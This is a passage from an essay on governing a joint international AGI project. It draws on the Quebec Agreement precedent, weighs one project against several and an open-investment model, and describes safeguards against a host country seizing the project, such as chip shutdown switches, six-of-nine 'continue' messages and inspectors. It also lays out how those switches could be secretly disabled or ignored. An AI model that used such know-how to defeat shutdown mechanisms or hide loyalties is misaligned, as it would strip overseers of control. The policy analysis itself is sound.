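During the Second World War, the American and British governments tried joint control of a much more dangerous technology, the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the American bomb project. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with other countries. On paper, Britain alone could stop the US from using the bomb, whereas it would take four of the smaller founders to block a major decision in the AI project.

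Britain never used this veto. Churchill approved the use of the bomb at the start of July 1945, and Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's formal consent at the joint committee in Washington on 4 July, twelve days before the first test. Britain also wanted to end the war with Japan, so nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped President Truman.

Cooperation soon collapsed. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue working together after the war until both countries decided to stop. Congress didn't know about this when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the US from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. In 1947 leading senators learned about the British veto and wanted it removed. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the US take all the uranium the Belgian Congo would produce in 1948 and 1949, in return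 for a limited exchange of technical information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958.

A secret promise between two leaders did not survive a change of government and a new law. The legislatures of all nine founders should therefore ratify an AI treaty openly, although the US Congress could still break it with a later law. Britain also lost bargaining power once its scientists had finished most of what the US needed from them. Its claim on the uranium gave it bargaining power for longer because the US kept needing more. The smaller founders of an AI project would do better to supply something the US needs continuously than to make one large contribution at the start.

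### One project or several

Even a well-governed joint project would put the most powerful AI in one place. Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

Rival projects have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a reason to do it. They also sell their best models to keep up with competitors, which gives the public access to more capable AI. A single project could promise to accept inspections and let other companies sell its models. But it could later reverse these policies, whereas a competitor doesn't need its permission to exist. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful.

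Having several projects also creates more targets. If each of four projects has an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is about 19%. With only one project, the chance is 5%, but nobody else has comparable AI to resist with. Four projects are therefore safer if the other three can stay close enough to the captured one to resist it, and more dangerous if one can suddenly pull far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage, but someone who had captured a rival project could also buy those weights.

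The main arguments for a single project are that it would reduce racing between Western companies and might be easier to protect from thieves. Davidson and Hadshar reply that regulation could slow the race and that governments could help secure several projects. A merger might also prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights.

The case for Intelsat for AGI is stronger when the alternative is a single American government project than when it is several well-regulated companies. With an American government project, there would be one project either way, and the treaty would at least give eight other governments some power to object. Forethought favours an international project overall, but lists the concentration of power among its main hesitations about the comparison with several companies.

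### A company that anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares. The company could refuse to build or sell a dangerous product, and the government of the country where it is based could also forbid it. If a government ran the project itself, it would need only its own approval.

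If someone trying to capture the project had an independent 20% chance of getting past each of two vetoes, they would have a 4% chance of getting past both. But both vetoes fail if a president and a chief executive make a deal. A government also can't veto a hidden loyalty it doesn't know about.

Control also depends on the share structure. Bostrom describes, as an illustration, three classes of share carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that the founders might get the third kind. If the founders owned 1% of all shares, all in that class, and everyone else had ordinary shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or 91% of the total. Millions of people around the world could own the other 99% of the company and still be unable to remove its chief executive. Bostrom would ideally spread voting power widely too, so a limit on votes per person would suit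 the plan better than a class with 1,000 votes per share.

The biggest danger for the two vetoes is nationalisation, which would leave only the government's veto. To discourage it, the host government would legally commit not to seize the company, and wealthy investors at home and abroad would lose money if it did. Some data centres would be in other countries, whose governments could take them over as a last resort. Bostrom also mentions that several parties together might be able to disable critical hardware remotely.

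This plan would be the easiest to start, since today's AI companies already resemble it and it needs no new treaty. Foreign governments would have less influence than if they held a seat on the project's board with a formal vote on major decisions, but they could buy voting shares, regulate sales in their own countries and put diplomatic pressure on the host country.

### If the host country uses force

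A US president could send soldiers into the American data centres as soon as the international project had built AGI, and no voting rule would stop them. The other founders would have to make the seizure fail, or make its consequences serious enough to deter the president from attempting it.

The non-US founders' best bargaining tool is the chip supply. The US depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought suggests that the chip-making countries could threaten to withhold their products or sell them to China, and that other countries could close their markets to American AI. It wants the non-US founders to form a coalition before negotiating with the US, much as European countries did over Intelsat.

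These threats could persuade the US to sign a treaty, and to honour it while it still needed more chips. They would be much less useful after a seizure, because stopping deliveries doesn't switch off installed chips. Forethought acknowledges that American dependence could end once the US had enough chips to build AGI. With Taiwan left out, the country that makes the chips would have neither a piece of the key nor a founder's switch.

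The shutdown switches could act faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar idea central to Plan A, its proposal for the US and China to slow AI down together. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would build its new data centres in a third country, where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

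Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) identifies three ways in which this could fail:

1. The other side might not notice a breach for days, and by then the cheat's AI could be far ahead.
2. The cheat could secretly disable the switches, or send troops to defend the data centres.
3. The other side might decide not to act, because shutting everything down would ruin its own economy as well.

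All three apply to Intelsat for AGI, and the second is worse because half of its computing power would be on American soil. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a self-accelerating burst of AI progress about five times faster. On that estimate, losing the foreign half would slow the US by a factor of only 1.6, so a year's progress would take 19 to 20 months. The switches would have to work inside the US, where American engineers would have physical control of the machines.

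A breach would also be hard to prove. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. A reply in defence of the plan accepts that such a procedure could improve it, but argues that even the looser deal would be better than no deal. Intelsat for AGI has such a procedure, which the founders could use to agree in advance what counts as a breach, such as refusing entry to an inspector.

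Changing the default would help with the third problem, the reluctance to act. In Plan A, chips in American data centres would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and chips in Chinese data centres would need them from the United States. The nine founders could design their chips to run only while at least six founders sent such messages. Any four could then stop the project by withholding them. A president who wanted to keep the chips running would need five other governments to keep cooperating, or a way to remove the mechanism.

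The six-of-nine rule would also tolerate mistakes. If each founder had a 5% chance of failing to send its message on a given day, and the failures were independent, the chance of four or more failing would be less than 0.1%. If all nine messages were necessary, the chance of a shutdown that day would be 37%.

Inspectors from several countries would need to watch the American chips for tampering, and the chips should stop working if the US expelled the inspectors. Putting more of the data centres in neutral countries would be safer still, but it would give the US less reason to join.

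*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing the creation of such a powerful model, so a host would have none to seize. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the level at which members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission for their own runs. Inspectors would monitor any site with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A president who broke this agreement would still have to develop a much more capable model, which would give other countries more time to respond. But Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
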